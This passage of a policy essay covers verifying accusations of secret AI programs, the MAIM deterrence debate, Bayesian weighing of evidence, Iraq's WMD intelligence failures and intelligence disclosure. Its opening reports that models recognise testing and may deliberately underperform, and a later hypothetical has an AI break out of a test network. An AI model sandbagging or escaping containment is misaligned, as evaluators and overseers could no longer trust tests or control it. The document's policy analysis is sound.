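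Inspectors could learn the most if the state let them in. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors might record the data passing between chips, or rerun part of a declared job and compare the results. Baker and colleagues think these methods need substantial research before anyone could rely on them against a determined state.

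Hidden sites are also a problem because inspectors need to know where to go. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so. Random visits are possible but laborious. Parshall estimates that finding a network of small hidden sites in the United States could in many cases take about as many visits as the federal workplace-safety agency makes each year, or roughly 30,000.

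If inspectors find the model and are allowed to test it, they will rely on a science of model testing that Scher and Thiergart describe as still in its early stages. Scher adds that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so a result can show only that investigators should look further. A model that does badly may be weak or may be deliberately underperforming. If it does well at hacking, the inspectors have evidence of capability but not of intent. Passing every test that a treaty required would not prove that a model was safe either, because, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, the treaty might require the wrong tests.

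### The dispute over whether MAIM is workable

MAIM, the thesis that states will sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, depends on states noticing such a bid. Several critics doubt that they can. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development lacks the clear red lines and visibility that helped nuclear deterrence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to superintelligence development, also objects in *Refining MAIM* that nobody could monitor the red lines.

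Arnold gives the most detailed version of this criticism. He thinks MAIM's supporters rely too heavily on chips, computing power and data centers as signs of progress, and that better algorithms could matter as much. The United States might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it was close to superintelligence and sabotage what was really a national cloud service. Or it might miss a new design that put China ahead. Each government would know that the other could make these mistakes. If American leaders feared that China was about to attack because of a false alarm, they would have a reason to strike first, and Chinese leaders could reason the same way. More spying wouldn't necessarily reduce these fears, because files copied to measure a rival's progress could also help the spying country catch up.

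Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also think that deterrence can improve visibility. States have little reason to open their laboratories to rivals, but a credible threat of sabotage would give them one, since they could admit inspectors to show that their data centers were harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they weren't hiding missile deployments. Hendrycks and Khoja add that once inspections were in place, states could agree on earlier red lines that left more time to respond.

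The reply is most persuasive for data centers that everyone already knows about, because their owners have billions of dollars of equipment to lose and can't deny it exists. It is weaker for a hidden program, because nobody can demand entry to a building they haven't found. Scher calls secret data centers the most difficult challenge for verification. The bargain also fails if inspectors can't tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, because an innocent government that lets them in may face sabotage anyway.

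Delaney also thinks that a stable version of MAIM depends on verification, since states that can't check on each other will feel pressure to break out first. He suggests that people who favor MAIM should not want AI companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to see some of what those companies are doing. That would be a strange policy for a government to defend to its own public, and it would make the theft that worries Arnold easier. He also says that espionage is better at tracking a technology than at predicting its effects, so an agency might know exactly what a rival had built and still be wrong about what the technology would do.

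Deterrence may survive this uncertainty, but a government that carries out the threat needs evidence that would persuade other states.

### A worked example

Suppose that, some months before the strike on the secret data center, the attacker's analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that the site hosts the alleged program. They then learn that the site's power use follows a pattern typical of training large models. All the numbers here are invented.

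In a hypothetical group of 100 similar sites, 10 host such a program. If the pattern appears at 6 of those 10 and at 18 of the other 90, it is three times as likely at a site with a program as at one without. Of the 24 sites with the pattern, 6 host a program, so each has a 25 percent chance of hosting one.

Next, an engineer who has left the country says that she worked on the program there. The analysts judge that they would be four times as likely to receive such a report if it were true. The odds were 1 to 3, so they become 4 to 3, or 57 percent. Then a second person tells the same story. If his report is independent and just as good, the odds rise to 16 to 3, or 84 percent. If he heard the story from the engineer, the figure stays at 57 percent. This is why the Court's warning about many reports with a single source matters so much. The analysts may not know whether his report is independent.

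They should also consider what they haven't heard. Suppose the agency reads enough of the rival's messages to have a 60 percent chance of picking up some mention of a real program, and it has found none. If two independent witnesses had put the estimate at 84 percent, the lack of any mention should lower it to about 68 percent.

The analysts should have started with a much lower probability if they had no particular reason to suspect this site and had picked it out by searching all of the world's data centers above 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 such data centers. If one of them hosted the program, the starting probability for this site would be 0.2 percent, and the power pattern and two independent witnesses would raise it to only about 9 percent.

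Leave those complications aside and return to 84 and 57 percent. They are the chances that the program exists. Suppose the analysts also think that, if it exists, there is a 50 percent chance that it is dangerous, and that, if it is dangerous, there is a 40 percent chance that the harm is imminent. Multiplying gives:

| Claim | Second report is independent | Second report repeats the first |
|---|---|---|
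| The program exists | 84% | 57% |
| It exists and is dangerous | 42% | 29% |
| It exists, is dangerous and the harm is imminent | 17% | 11% |

Whether or not the two witnesses were independent, a judge who used the balance of probabilities would find that the program existed and reject the claim of imminent danger. Under a standard of clear and convincing evidence, taken as 75 percent, even a finding that the program existed would depend on the witnesses' independence. No claim in the table would meet a standard of conclusive proof. The power readings and witnesses might meet a prima facie standard for the program's existence, but not for danger or imminence. The 50 and 40 percent estimates for those are the analysts' opinions, and a judge would want to know what they were based on.

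Lawyers for the attacker would probably prefer to argue that it had a reasonable basis for its belief. They could make that argument about the program's existence, but hardly about an imminent danger to which their own analysts gave a 17 percent probability. The "credible evidence" test in the draft treaty against superintelligence would be much easier to pass. The engineer's report might be enough by itself if she said the program was building superintelligence.

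The cost-benefit formula would also support a strike under some assumptions. If a strike did a tenth as much harm as the disaster and had an even chance of preventing it, the threshold would be 20 percent. The formula doesn't require the harm to be imminent, so if "dangerous" means that the program will cause the disaster unless somebody stops it, the relevant figures are 42 and 29 percent, both above the threshold. The attacker would then bomb a site that it believed was probably not dangerous.

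More evidence that the program exists would barely help the claim of self-defense. Even if the analysts became certain that it exists, the chance of an imminent danger would rise only to 20 percent. For that chance to pass 50 percent, they would also have to be more than about 70 percent sure that the program was dangerous and equally sure that, if it was, the harm was imminent. More satellite pictures would not make them that sure of both.

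## Testing intelligence before relying on it: Iraq, 2002 to 2003

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, but they were wrong. Their evidence was much like that in the example above, a few witnesses and some pictures of buildings. The United States and Britain invaded five months later. Official inquiries have since made many of the files public, so outsiders can trace particular claims from the first report to the public speech and see where each went wrong.

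### What the weapons evidence had to prove

The formal American and British legal case for invading Iraq rested mainly on three Security Council resolutions, although many people remember the invasion as pre-emptive self-defense. Resolution 678 (1990) authorized force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the area. Resolution 687 (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Resolution 1441 (November 2002) found Iraq in "material breach" of those terms, gave it "a final opportunity" to comply and warned of "serious consequences".

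The British government argued that the ceasefire had only suspended the authority to use force, so a further breach revived it. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), the report of Lord Butler's inquiry, sets out this argument and records that the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had seen no justification for force in self-defense against an imminent threat. Other lawyers thought that the Council had to decide again before anyone attacked. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned over the government's position and told the inquiry that she disagreed about the law, not the intelligence.

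On the British theory, the invaders had to prove only that Iraq had failed to comply, not that it had weapons or was about to attack anyone. Even this was demanding. In March 2002, British officials advised that the Council's permanent members would want "incontrovertible" proof of large-scale activity, and that the intelligence wasn't good enough. A year later Goldsmith told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that he needed "strong factual grounds" and hard evidence of non-compliance. Goldsmith's office then asked Blair himself to confirm that Iraq was in further breach, though the legality of his own decision depended on that fact. Blair's private secretary replied the next day that this was Blair's "unequivocal view".

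The Joint Intelligence Committee, which draws together British intelligence for ministers, could have helped him more. It never went beyond an initial assessment of the weapons declaration Iraq made in December 2002. Butler's inquiry was surprised that nobody re-examined the intelligence early in 2003, as inspectors kept finding nothing.

The public heard a different case, that Iraq's weapons were a present threat. President Bush consistently gave this as the reason for war from October 2002 until the invasion, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Voters would hardly have supported an invasion over gaps in Iraq's paperwork, even if those gaps might establish a breach. So the British government argued in a public dossier in September 2002 that the weapons existed, and the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, argued the same before the Security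 Council on 5 February 2003.

### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001, American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a very strong aluminum alloy. Authorities in Jordan stopped a shipment three months later, which gave analysts the unusual advantage of real samples. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at enormous speed. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were too narrow and thick-walled for that, and were more likely meant for artillery rockets.

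Bush appointed the WMD Commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) explains how the wrong side won the argument over the tubes. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, said the tubes would make poor rockets. Its two main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of Iraq's 81-millimeter rocket. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it built that rocket from tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same size. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

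The number of tubes was also odd for a centrifuge program, though a rocket factory could use that many. The Energy Department estimated that making one bomb a year would take 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges built from such tubes. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, far more than any country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever run.

In October 2002 the U.S. intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint judgment. Most of them called the aluminum tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the tubes. The British government conceded in its dossier that it had no definitive intelligence that the tubes were meant for a nuclear program, but left out that they would need substantial re-engineering for that use.

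Powell told the Council that the tubes were for enrichment, though he acknowledged "differences of opinion". *Contested Case* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003), a rebuttal issued the next day, pointed out that UN inspectors had already disagreed. Nine days before Powell spoke, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), had reported that the tubes were not suitable for centrifuges.

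After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, concluded that rockets best explained the purchases. It also found a likely reason for the very exact measurements Iraq had demanded, which the CIA had taken as a sign of nuclear work. The rockets were inaccurate, and an official was impatient for results. His engineers had no time to find the cause, so they tightened the specifications and hoped this would help.

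### Curveball's laboratories

Most of the American evidence about mobile biological laboratories came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him but wouldn't let Americans question him. It passed what he said to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which circulated it in almost 100 reports. The Pentagon's service regarded itself as a "conduit" and didn't try to check whether he was telling the truth.

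Curveball said that Iraq was making biological agents in vehicles to evade inspectors. The October 2002 estimate attributed this claim to multiple sources: Curveball and three others, who had provided one report each. The Pentagon's intelligence service had warned in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but it failed to withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another of the three took back his story after the war.

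The WMD Commission found repeated warnings about Curveball. An American officer who met him in May 2000 noticed that he seemed badly hung over and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service handling him had said he spoke none. In 2001, pictures of one site showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used, but analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put it up temporarily to deceive satellites. In April 2002, a second foreign intelligence service wrote that it believed much of his reporting but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service handling Curveball said over lunch that he was "crazy" and might be inventing things.

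The argument over Curveball peaked at a meeting on 19 December 2002, when a CIA group chief told colleagues that they shouldn't rely on him. The agency's analyst on Iraqi biological weapons replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The group chief objected that the corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described, and that he could have taken some of the rest from published material. The official who had called the meeting sided with the analyst and played down the doubts in his summary.

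Powell spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful material from his speech, but the commission found no evidence that anyone told him about these doubts. The division chief said he had warned the CIA's director and his deputy, but the director denied it and the deputy didn't remember it. Powell then told the Council that the United States had "firsthand descriptions of biological weapons factories on wheels and on rails".

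Some outsiders were skeptical at once. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, said his teams had examined two suspected mobile laboratories, which turned out to be food-testing trucks, and had never found a real one. Raymond Zilinskas, a microbiologist and former inspector, pointed out that fermentation normally takes 36 to 48 hours, not the 24 that Powell had suggested.

The British relied largely on the same man. They wrote in their dossier that recent intelligence "confirms" the existence of mobile facilities. The informant whose report they treated as confirmation had described equipment supposedly for making protein for people and animals. He was suspicious of it but hadn't connected it with biological warfare.

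After the war, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret project began there. He had also described a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed he was abroad at the time. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004. The Iraq Survey Group found no mobile program and judged that two trailers captured in 2003 were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

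### Uranium from Niger

A foreign intelligence service told the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002 that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. The CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former American ambassador, to ask about the deal. A former prime minister of Niger told Wilson he knew of no such contract, though he had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and suspected it wanted to discuss uranium.

In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers that appeared to document a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned that they might be fake. The CIA took months to examine them and meanwhile kept telling officials about the deal without mentioning the warning. On 28 January 2003 President Bush said in his State of the Union address that the British government had learned that Iraq had sought "significant quantities of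 uranium from Africa".

The IAEA recognized the papers as forgeries as soon as it reviewed them. They contained forged signatures and misspelled words, gave officials the wrong titles, and referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The agency reported the forgery to the Security Council on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion.

The inquiries disagree about whether the forgery is enough to reject the claim. The British had written in their dossier only that Iraq "sought" uranium, and the Committee of Privy Counsellors considered that statement well-founded. Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999, several sources said they had gone there for uranium, and the British hadn't seen the forged papers when they wrote the dossier. The committee added that the intelligence was credible because uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports.

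The last argument is weak, because Niger's exports would make a uranium deal sound equally plausible to someone inventing one. The CIA decided in June 2003 that, without the false documents, it no longer had enough evidence that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had done so after 1991. It found one offer of uranium, from a Ugandan businessman, which Iraqi diplomats had apparently turned down because of UN sanctions. The fairest summary is probably still the IAEA's statement that it had no indication of an attempt but couldn't show that Iraq had never made one.

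### The 45-minute claim

The best-known claim in the British dossier was that Iraq could deploy some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order to use them. It came from a vague report, passed through a chain of informants, that Iraqi forces needed 20 minutes on average, and 45 at most, to move such munitions into place.

British intelligence staff had concluded that the 45-minute claim referred to moving battlefield munitions from a forward store to nearby units. The Committee of Privy Counsellors thought any well-organized army might move them faster. But the government didn't specify the type of weapon in the dossier, and some newspapers took the claim to be about ballistic missiles. A BBC radio reporter mentioned it that morning together with a threat to British bases on Cyprus. Blair later said he hadn't known until after the war that the claim meant battlefield weapons.

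Brian Jones, who ran the defense intelligence branch responsible for such weapons, had put his concerns about the wording in writing five days before publication. The committee agreed with him. One witness told the committee that an accurate version would have said that a source claimed some weapons might be deployable within 45 minutes, but that nobody knew which weapons or in what circumstances.

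Inspectors couldn't easily test a claim about speed, but they could look for the munitions. By the time Powell spoke, they had carried out more than 400 inspections in about two months. They had found no weapons of mass destruction, according to Cortright and colleagues. The Iraq Survey Group later thought it unlikely that Iraq had deployed any for battlefield use, and Britain's Secret Intelligence Service came to doubt one of the people who had passed on the report.

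### How weak reports became confident claims

Officials mistook repetition for confirmation. The WMD Commission noted that the president's daily briefings kept returning to the same subjects, which gave an impression of mounting evidence even when every report came from one source. Governments also gave each other this impression. At a 2001 meeting, several countries' intelligence services all judged the core reporting from a single source, Curveball, to be reliable.

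Words also changed meaning as they moved from analysts to the public. When the agencies called Curveball "credible", they apparently meant that his story was technically plausible, but anyone else would have thought he was trustworthy. American officials had started an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons months before the classified estimate, and when they tried to make the two agree, phrases such as "we assess" dropped out of the estimate's main conclusions. In Britain, the dossier omitted the classified assessments' warnings about how little intelligence there was. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace lists many statements in which American leaders said "we know" when "we suspect" would have been accurate. Powell told the Council that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources".

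Another mistake was to treat missing records as evidence of hidden weapons. Inspectors had estimated how much chemical and biological agent Iraq once made, and Iraq couldn't document what had happened to all of it. Bush listed the quantities in his State of the Union address and said that Saddam Hussein had given no evidence of destroying them. The day before, Blix had told the Security Council that UN reports on these gaps "do not contend that weapons of mass destruction remain in Iraq". The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its biological weapons, probably in 1991 and 1992. Because no inspectors had been present, Iraq had great difficulty proving the destruction.

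The deepest problem was that few analysts questioned the assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons programs. They had badly underestimated its nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War and were determined not to be fooled again. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they called it a cover story. They thought its willingness to pay up to $17.50 a tube showed how badly it wanted them, although an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise version. In a memorandum on the mobile laboratories, the CIA even argued that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden".

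That reasoning is a mistake in arithmetic as well as judgment. Finding nothing should lower an estimate, as it did in the example of the intercepted messages. If an analyst is 80 percent sure that the laboratories exist, and each search has an even chance of finding one if they do, three independent failures should leave her only 33 percent sure. If she decides that Iraq hides things so well that the searches had no chance of succeeding, she should stay at 80 percent, since a failed search can't make her more confident that the laboratories exist.

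Secrecy made these errors harder to catch. A late report that Iraq was producing chemical and biological agents reassured the people drafting the British dossier, but the government's experts in defense intelligence never saw it. The Secret Intelligence Service withdrew the report in July 2003.

### What can be said for the governments

There was good reason to suspect Iraq. It had used chemical weapons against Iran, hidden much of its nuclear program and denied making biological weapons until 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law defected. It was also developing missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed. *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016), which introduced the findings of a long British inquiry into the war, accepted that Saddam was violating obligations that the Security Council had imposed.

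An accuser normally bears the burden of proof, but those obligations gave Iraq a specific duty to account for its weapons, so its failure to do so was itself a breach. A government that said only that Iraq had not shown what happened to its anthrax would have had a strong factual case, but the duty did not justify claiming that Iraq still had it.

Iraq's cooperation was grudging, but that didn't make the matter urgent. Blix and ElBaradei both reported in January 2003 that inspectors were getting prompt access to sites. ElBaradei's agency expected that, with Iraq's active cooperation, it could give credible assurance within a few months that Iraq had no nuclear weapons program. The invading countries chose not to wait for this evidence, which might have shown that their own was wrong.

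Defenders of Bush and Blair also point out that other countries' intelligence services believed much the same things. The Committee of Privy Counsellors confirms this, which is a good answer to the charge that the two leaders made the threat up. It is weaker evidence that the belief was reasonable, because the services shared sources and had all made the same mistake in 1991. Their confidence also varied. The British were more cautious than the CIA about the tubes, and the Australians kept changing their minds. Two of the main informants whom British intelligence still trusted after the war had given a less worrying picture than those whose reports were discredited.

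### Whether politics shaped the intelligence

The WMD Commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons and blamed poor collection and poor analysis. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgment, and all the analysts it asked denied that this had happened. The US Senate's intelligence committee, in its 2004 report, also found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts into changing their conclusions. It criticized "serious lapses" at the Army's rocket center and in the Pentagon's handling of Curveball.

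The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace drew nearly the opposite inference from the public record. It pointed to Vice President Cheney's repeated visits to the CIA, officials' demands for raw intelligence and a separate intelligence operation that political appointees set up in the Pentagon. The agencies had also written their estimate in unusual haste, and it contained an unusual number of dissents. The Endowment thought it "strains credulity" that none of this influenced anyone, though it admitted that the evidence was only suggestive.

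In Britain, Butler's committee found no deliberate distortion and no sign that assessments had been shaped to suit policy. But it thought publishing the dossier in the Joint Intelligence Committee's name was a mistake, because this put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. Chilcot was harsher in 2016. According to The New Daily's *Britain went to war ‘on flawed intelligence’* (2016), he found that Blair's government had presented the evidence "with a certainty that was not justified" and had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful options. He took no view on whether the war was legal.

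Chilcot faulted both Blair and the Joint Intelligence Committee for the dossier. Blair wrote in its foreword that the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Iraq had such weapons. Chilcot concluded, The Independent reported, that this wording reflected what Blair believed and not what the committee had judged. He faulted the committee for failing to correct Blair. The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain’s intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war* adds that in December 2001 the Foreign Office had advised ministers about Iraq's weapons in firmer language than the committee's.

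Some of the disagreement comes from the inquiries' different instructions. Bush's order didn't authorize the WMD Commission to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, where Chilcot found much of the fault. The inquiries also meant different things by "pressure". None of them found that a politician had ordered an analyst to change a conclusion. It is much more likely that analysts knew which conclusions would be welcome.

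The WMD Commission's own report contains good evidence of this. An Energy Department analyst denied any pressure but told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its nuclear program. Two CIA analysts who pressed for corrections after the invasion had to leave their unit. The analysts' denials don't settle the matter, because someone who sincerely came to share the prevailing view won't remember being forced to accept it.

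### Checks for a claim about a secret AI program

No Security Council resolution obliges a state to account for its AI program as Iraq had to account for its weapons, so an accuser would have to prove more than a gap in the records. Most of the mistakes over Iraq would be easy to repeat. Somebody who hears that a rival is secretly building a dangerous AI could start with these checks:

1. **Count the people, not the reports.** If three governments describe the same laboratory, one engineer may have told all of them. Ask whether anyone making the accusation has questioned her directly.
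2. **Find the specialists who disagree.** An intelligence agency's AI experts may know very little about industrial cooling, and the people who install it may have an ordinary explanation for an odd building.
3. **Compare the public claim with the original wording.** "Could" may have become "can", or an important condition may have disappeared. An AI that "can shut down a power grid" may have done so only in a simulation, with human help.
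4. **Don't turn missing chips into a hidden data center.** Chips that nobody can trace may be training a secret model, but they may also be broken, resold or still in their boxes.
5. **Ask what would count against the accusation.** If the accuser treats an empty building as proof of concealment and a denial as a cover story, no inspection could ever clear the accused.
6. **Check the dull facts.** Look at dates, job titles and travel records, and at whether the informant still worked there when the events supposedly happened.
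7. **Look for corrections.** Find out what inspectors or new informants have learned since, and whether the accuser has withdrawn anything.

Suppose the foreign minister of the country that bombed the data center announces that several sources confirm the rival was weeks from completing an AI able to cripple foreign power grids. But according to the classified assessment behind the announcement, an engineer told an allied service that her team was trying to build such an AI and hoped to finish within months. A second informant agreed, but he used to share an office with her, so his account may not be independent.

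The first check shows that the "several sources" may be only one. The third shows that the minister presented a hope as a schedule and changed "months" to "weeks". The engineer may still be right, and her report would justify a serious investigation, but it doesn't support what the minister said.

Outsiders could make only some of these checks, because they wouldn't have the assessment. In February 2003, anyone could have compared Powell's claim about the tubes with ElBaradei's report, or asked a microbiologist how long fermentation takes. But nobody outside a few intelligence services could have known that the main witness to the mobile laboratories had never spoken to the people vouching for him.

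## Disclosing evidence without exposing its sources

Governments kept their files on Iraq closed partly to protect the people and methods behind them, and a government with good evidence has the same reason for secrecy. The government that bombed the data center has an intercepted phone call it doesn't want to make public. Releasing the recording would let other states judge the call for themselves, but the rival would work out which line the attacker tapped and stop using it. The attacker can go on listening only if it keeps the recording secret and asks other states to trust its account.

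In 1927, Britain lost a source of intelligence by disclosing what it had learned from it. Ministers quoted deciphered Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with the Soviet Union, and Moscow then changed to a cipher that British codebreakers couldn't read.

The details that make a report convincing are often the ones that expose its source. Suppose the attacker has an informant working in the rival's laboratory. If the attacker announces only that "an engineer" thinks the AI is dangerous, she is safe, but nobody has much reason to believe the claim. If it adds that the AI broke out of a test network on 3 May and that the director told a meeting about it the next morning, experts can start checking the story, but the rival can also question the eight people who attended. The attacker may then lose her future reports, which might have included news that the program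 had stopped.

### Letting an international agency keep the secret

A state can show its evidence to an organization that can act on it without publishing it. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) studied whether this works for nuclear weapons. They argue that states often want to reveal that others are breaking international rules, but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods. On their theory, international organizations can help by keeping this information secret, although they are usually thought to help by making information public.

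Carnegie and Carson tested the idea on the IAEA. They collected new data on when states had disclosed intelligence to the agency and analyzed every known case of a state seeking nuclear weapons. As the agency got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

The theory predicts the increase in sharing, but the agency was changing in other ways too. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, describes how it turned its attention to secret sites after the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's hidden nuclear program. That shift would probably have brought in more tips about such sites even if the agency's protections for confidential information had stayed the same. The fall in suspected facilities is even harder to interpret, since it could mean that fewer states were cheating or that those cheating had become more careful.

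An early case shows both the value of sharing intelligence and the trouble it can cause. In February 1993, American officials showed the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency satellite pictures of two sites at Yongbyon where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste. The board demanded access to the sites. North Korea complained that the agency was using another country's intelligence against it, and announced the next month that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

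Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, explains why national intelligence agencies and international inspection bodies need each other. A national agency is flexible and better at finding the first signs of a secret program. An international body has the legitimacy to send inspectors, who can confirm or disprove the allegation on site. Arms control agreements generally allow intelligence sharing, which Acton considers critical to verifying them. But he adds that sharing is controversial and creates risks for both sides.

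The main risk for the international body is that it will seem to work for whoever supplies the intelligence. Hibbs reports that Russian diplomats called the agency's methods "intelligence-driven" rather than "information-driven", the agency's own term. They worried that bad information might give the United States cover to interfere in countries friendly to Russia. Iran's ambassador went further, telling the agency's board that Western countries wanted to use the agency to get into developing countries' national security affairs. His complaint was easier to believe because, a few days earlier, officials from a country hostile to Iran's nuclear program had leaked a document with weapon calculations to the Associated Press.

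The agency may also struggle to check what it receives. A state that hands over a photograph will often degrade it first to hide how good its cameras are, which Hibbs says makes it harder to authenticate. Much depends on the director general's judgment. ElBaradei rejected the intelligence about Iraq in 2003, while his successor, Yukiya Amano, accepted intelligence about Iran in 2011 and published his findings.

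Carnegie and Carson concede that confidential sharing gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence. A state with many satellites can choose which rivals it reports to the agency. Even if every report is true, the agency may get a distorted view of the world if it sees only reports about one country's cheating.

States also have a reason for silence besides protecting sources. In an earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicizing a violation can cause more of them. Other states may conclude that cheating is common and no longer shameful, or they may feel threatened and start cheating in self-defense. The article's formal model has three states: a violator, an enforcer that notices the violation, and a bystander that learns of it only if the enforcer reveals it. The enforcer gains by going public if it can force the violator to stop, but otherwise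 publicity may only turn the bystander into a second violator. Declassified documents fit this pattern, showing that American leaders hid other countries' nuclear progress when they thought it was irreversible and likely to spread, and otherwise shared what they knew.

The same could happen with AI. If a government announced that its rival was a few months from superintelligence, it might frighten a third country into starting its own secret program. An attacker's silence before a strike is therefore not good evidence that it had nothing to disclose.

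### What other governments saw and believed

Governments have tried several compromises between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Form of disclosure | Example | What outsiders received | Whom it convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence | Cuba, 1962 | Aerial photographs | Most governments outside the Soviet bloc |
| Summary without sources | Syria, 2013 | Conclusions, a death toll and a map | Several allied governments, but not enough British legislators to support force |
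| Many early warnings | Ukraine, 2021 to 2022 | Troop estimates and alleged plots | Some allies early, others only when Russia invaded |
| Closed briefing | NATO, October 2001 | A statement that the evidence was compelling | The allies who attended |
| Independent review | Salisbury, 2018 | Confirmation of which poison the attackers used | Most states, on that point only |

Publishing the photographs of Cuba revealed little about how the United States spied. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, so it already knew that such planes existed and roughly what they could photograph. When the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, wouldn't tell the Security Council whether there were missiles in Cuba, Adlai Stevenson put the enlarged pictures on easels. Zorin reminded the Council that Stevenson had shown it a misleading photograph before. In April 1961, during the Bay of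 Pigs invasion, Stevenson had held up a picture of a bomber that he believed a Cuban defector had flown, but the CIA had painted the plane to look Cuban. Raw evidence can be fake too, but the missile pictures were more persuasive because there were many of them, American officials had already shown them to allies privately, and other planes could go back and take more.

Publishing a photograph of a data center would reveal just as little about sources, but the photograph would be much less persuasive because it can't show what the chips are doing.

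Rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus, Syria, on 21 August 2013. Nine days later the White House published a short assessment that blamed the Syrian government with "high confidence". It described the kinds of intelligence it relied on, including an intercepted conversation in which an official confirmed the use of chemical weapons, but withheld the recordings and most of the detail to protect sources and methods. The Americans counted 1,429 dead, while Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee said at least 350, and readers could not work out why the figures were so far apart.

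The committee had published its own brief letter on 29 August, calling it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. That evening the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against a motion that would have prepared the way for military action. Many members doubted that bombing would help, so the vote wasn't only about the intelligence. But the prime minister, David Cameron, admitted that Iraq had damaged public trust in such claims. Readers of a summary have to rely on the record of the government that issued it, and Britain's record was poor.

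UN inspectors were already in Damascus. On 16 September they reported "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had carried sarin, though they had no mandate to say who was responsible. They published laboratory results and the directions from which some of the rockets had come, so outsiders could argue about these. Two American weapons specialists, Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol, later calculated that one type of rocket could fly only about two kilometers, which was hard to reconcile with the map in the White House assessment. This didn't show that the Syrian government was innocent, but the original summary had made that sort of error hard to find.

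The United States and Britain disclosed far more before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, issuing a stream of warnings from late 2021. American officials estimated that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, and in February 2022 they said that it might film a staged attack as a pretext. Britain accused Moscow of planning to install a friendly government in Kyiv. Commercial satellite companies published pictures of the troops, so anyone could check the buildup, but nobody outside the intelligence services could check the alleged plots. When a reporter asked for evidence of the plan to stage a film, the State Department's spokesman replied in effect that his own statement was the evidence.

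French and German officials doubted until very late that Russia would invade, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that the warnings were causing panic. On 17 February, a week before Russia invaded, the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the Security Council he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one", and acknowledged that people remembered earlier intelligence that had turned out to be wrong.

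Those warnings are the best argument for disclosing early and often, but they are a poor fit for a state that is planning an attack of its own. If Russia had not invaded, the United States would have lost some credibility, but its mistake would have killed no one. The invasion also proved the warnings right. A state that bombs a data center to prevent an attack cannot get that kind of proof, because no attack follows whether the forecast was right or wrong.

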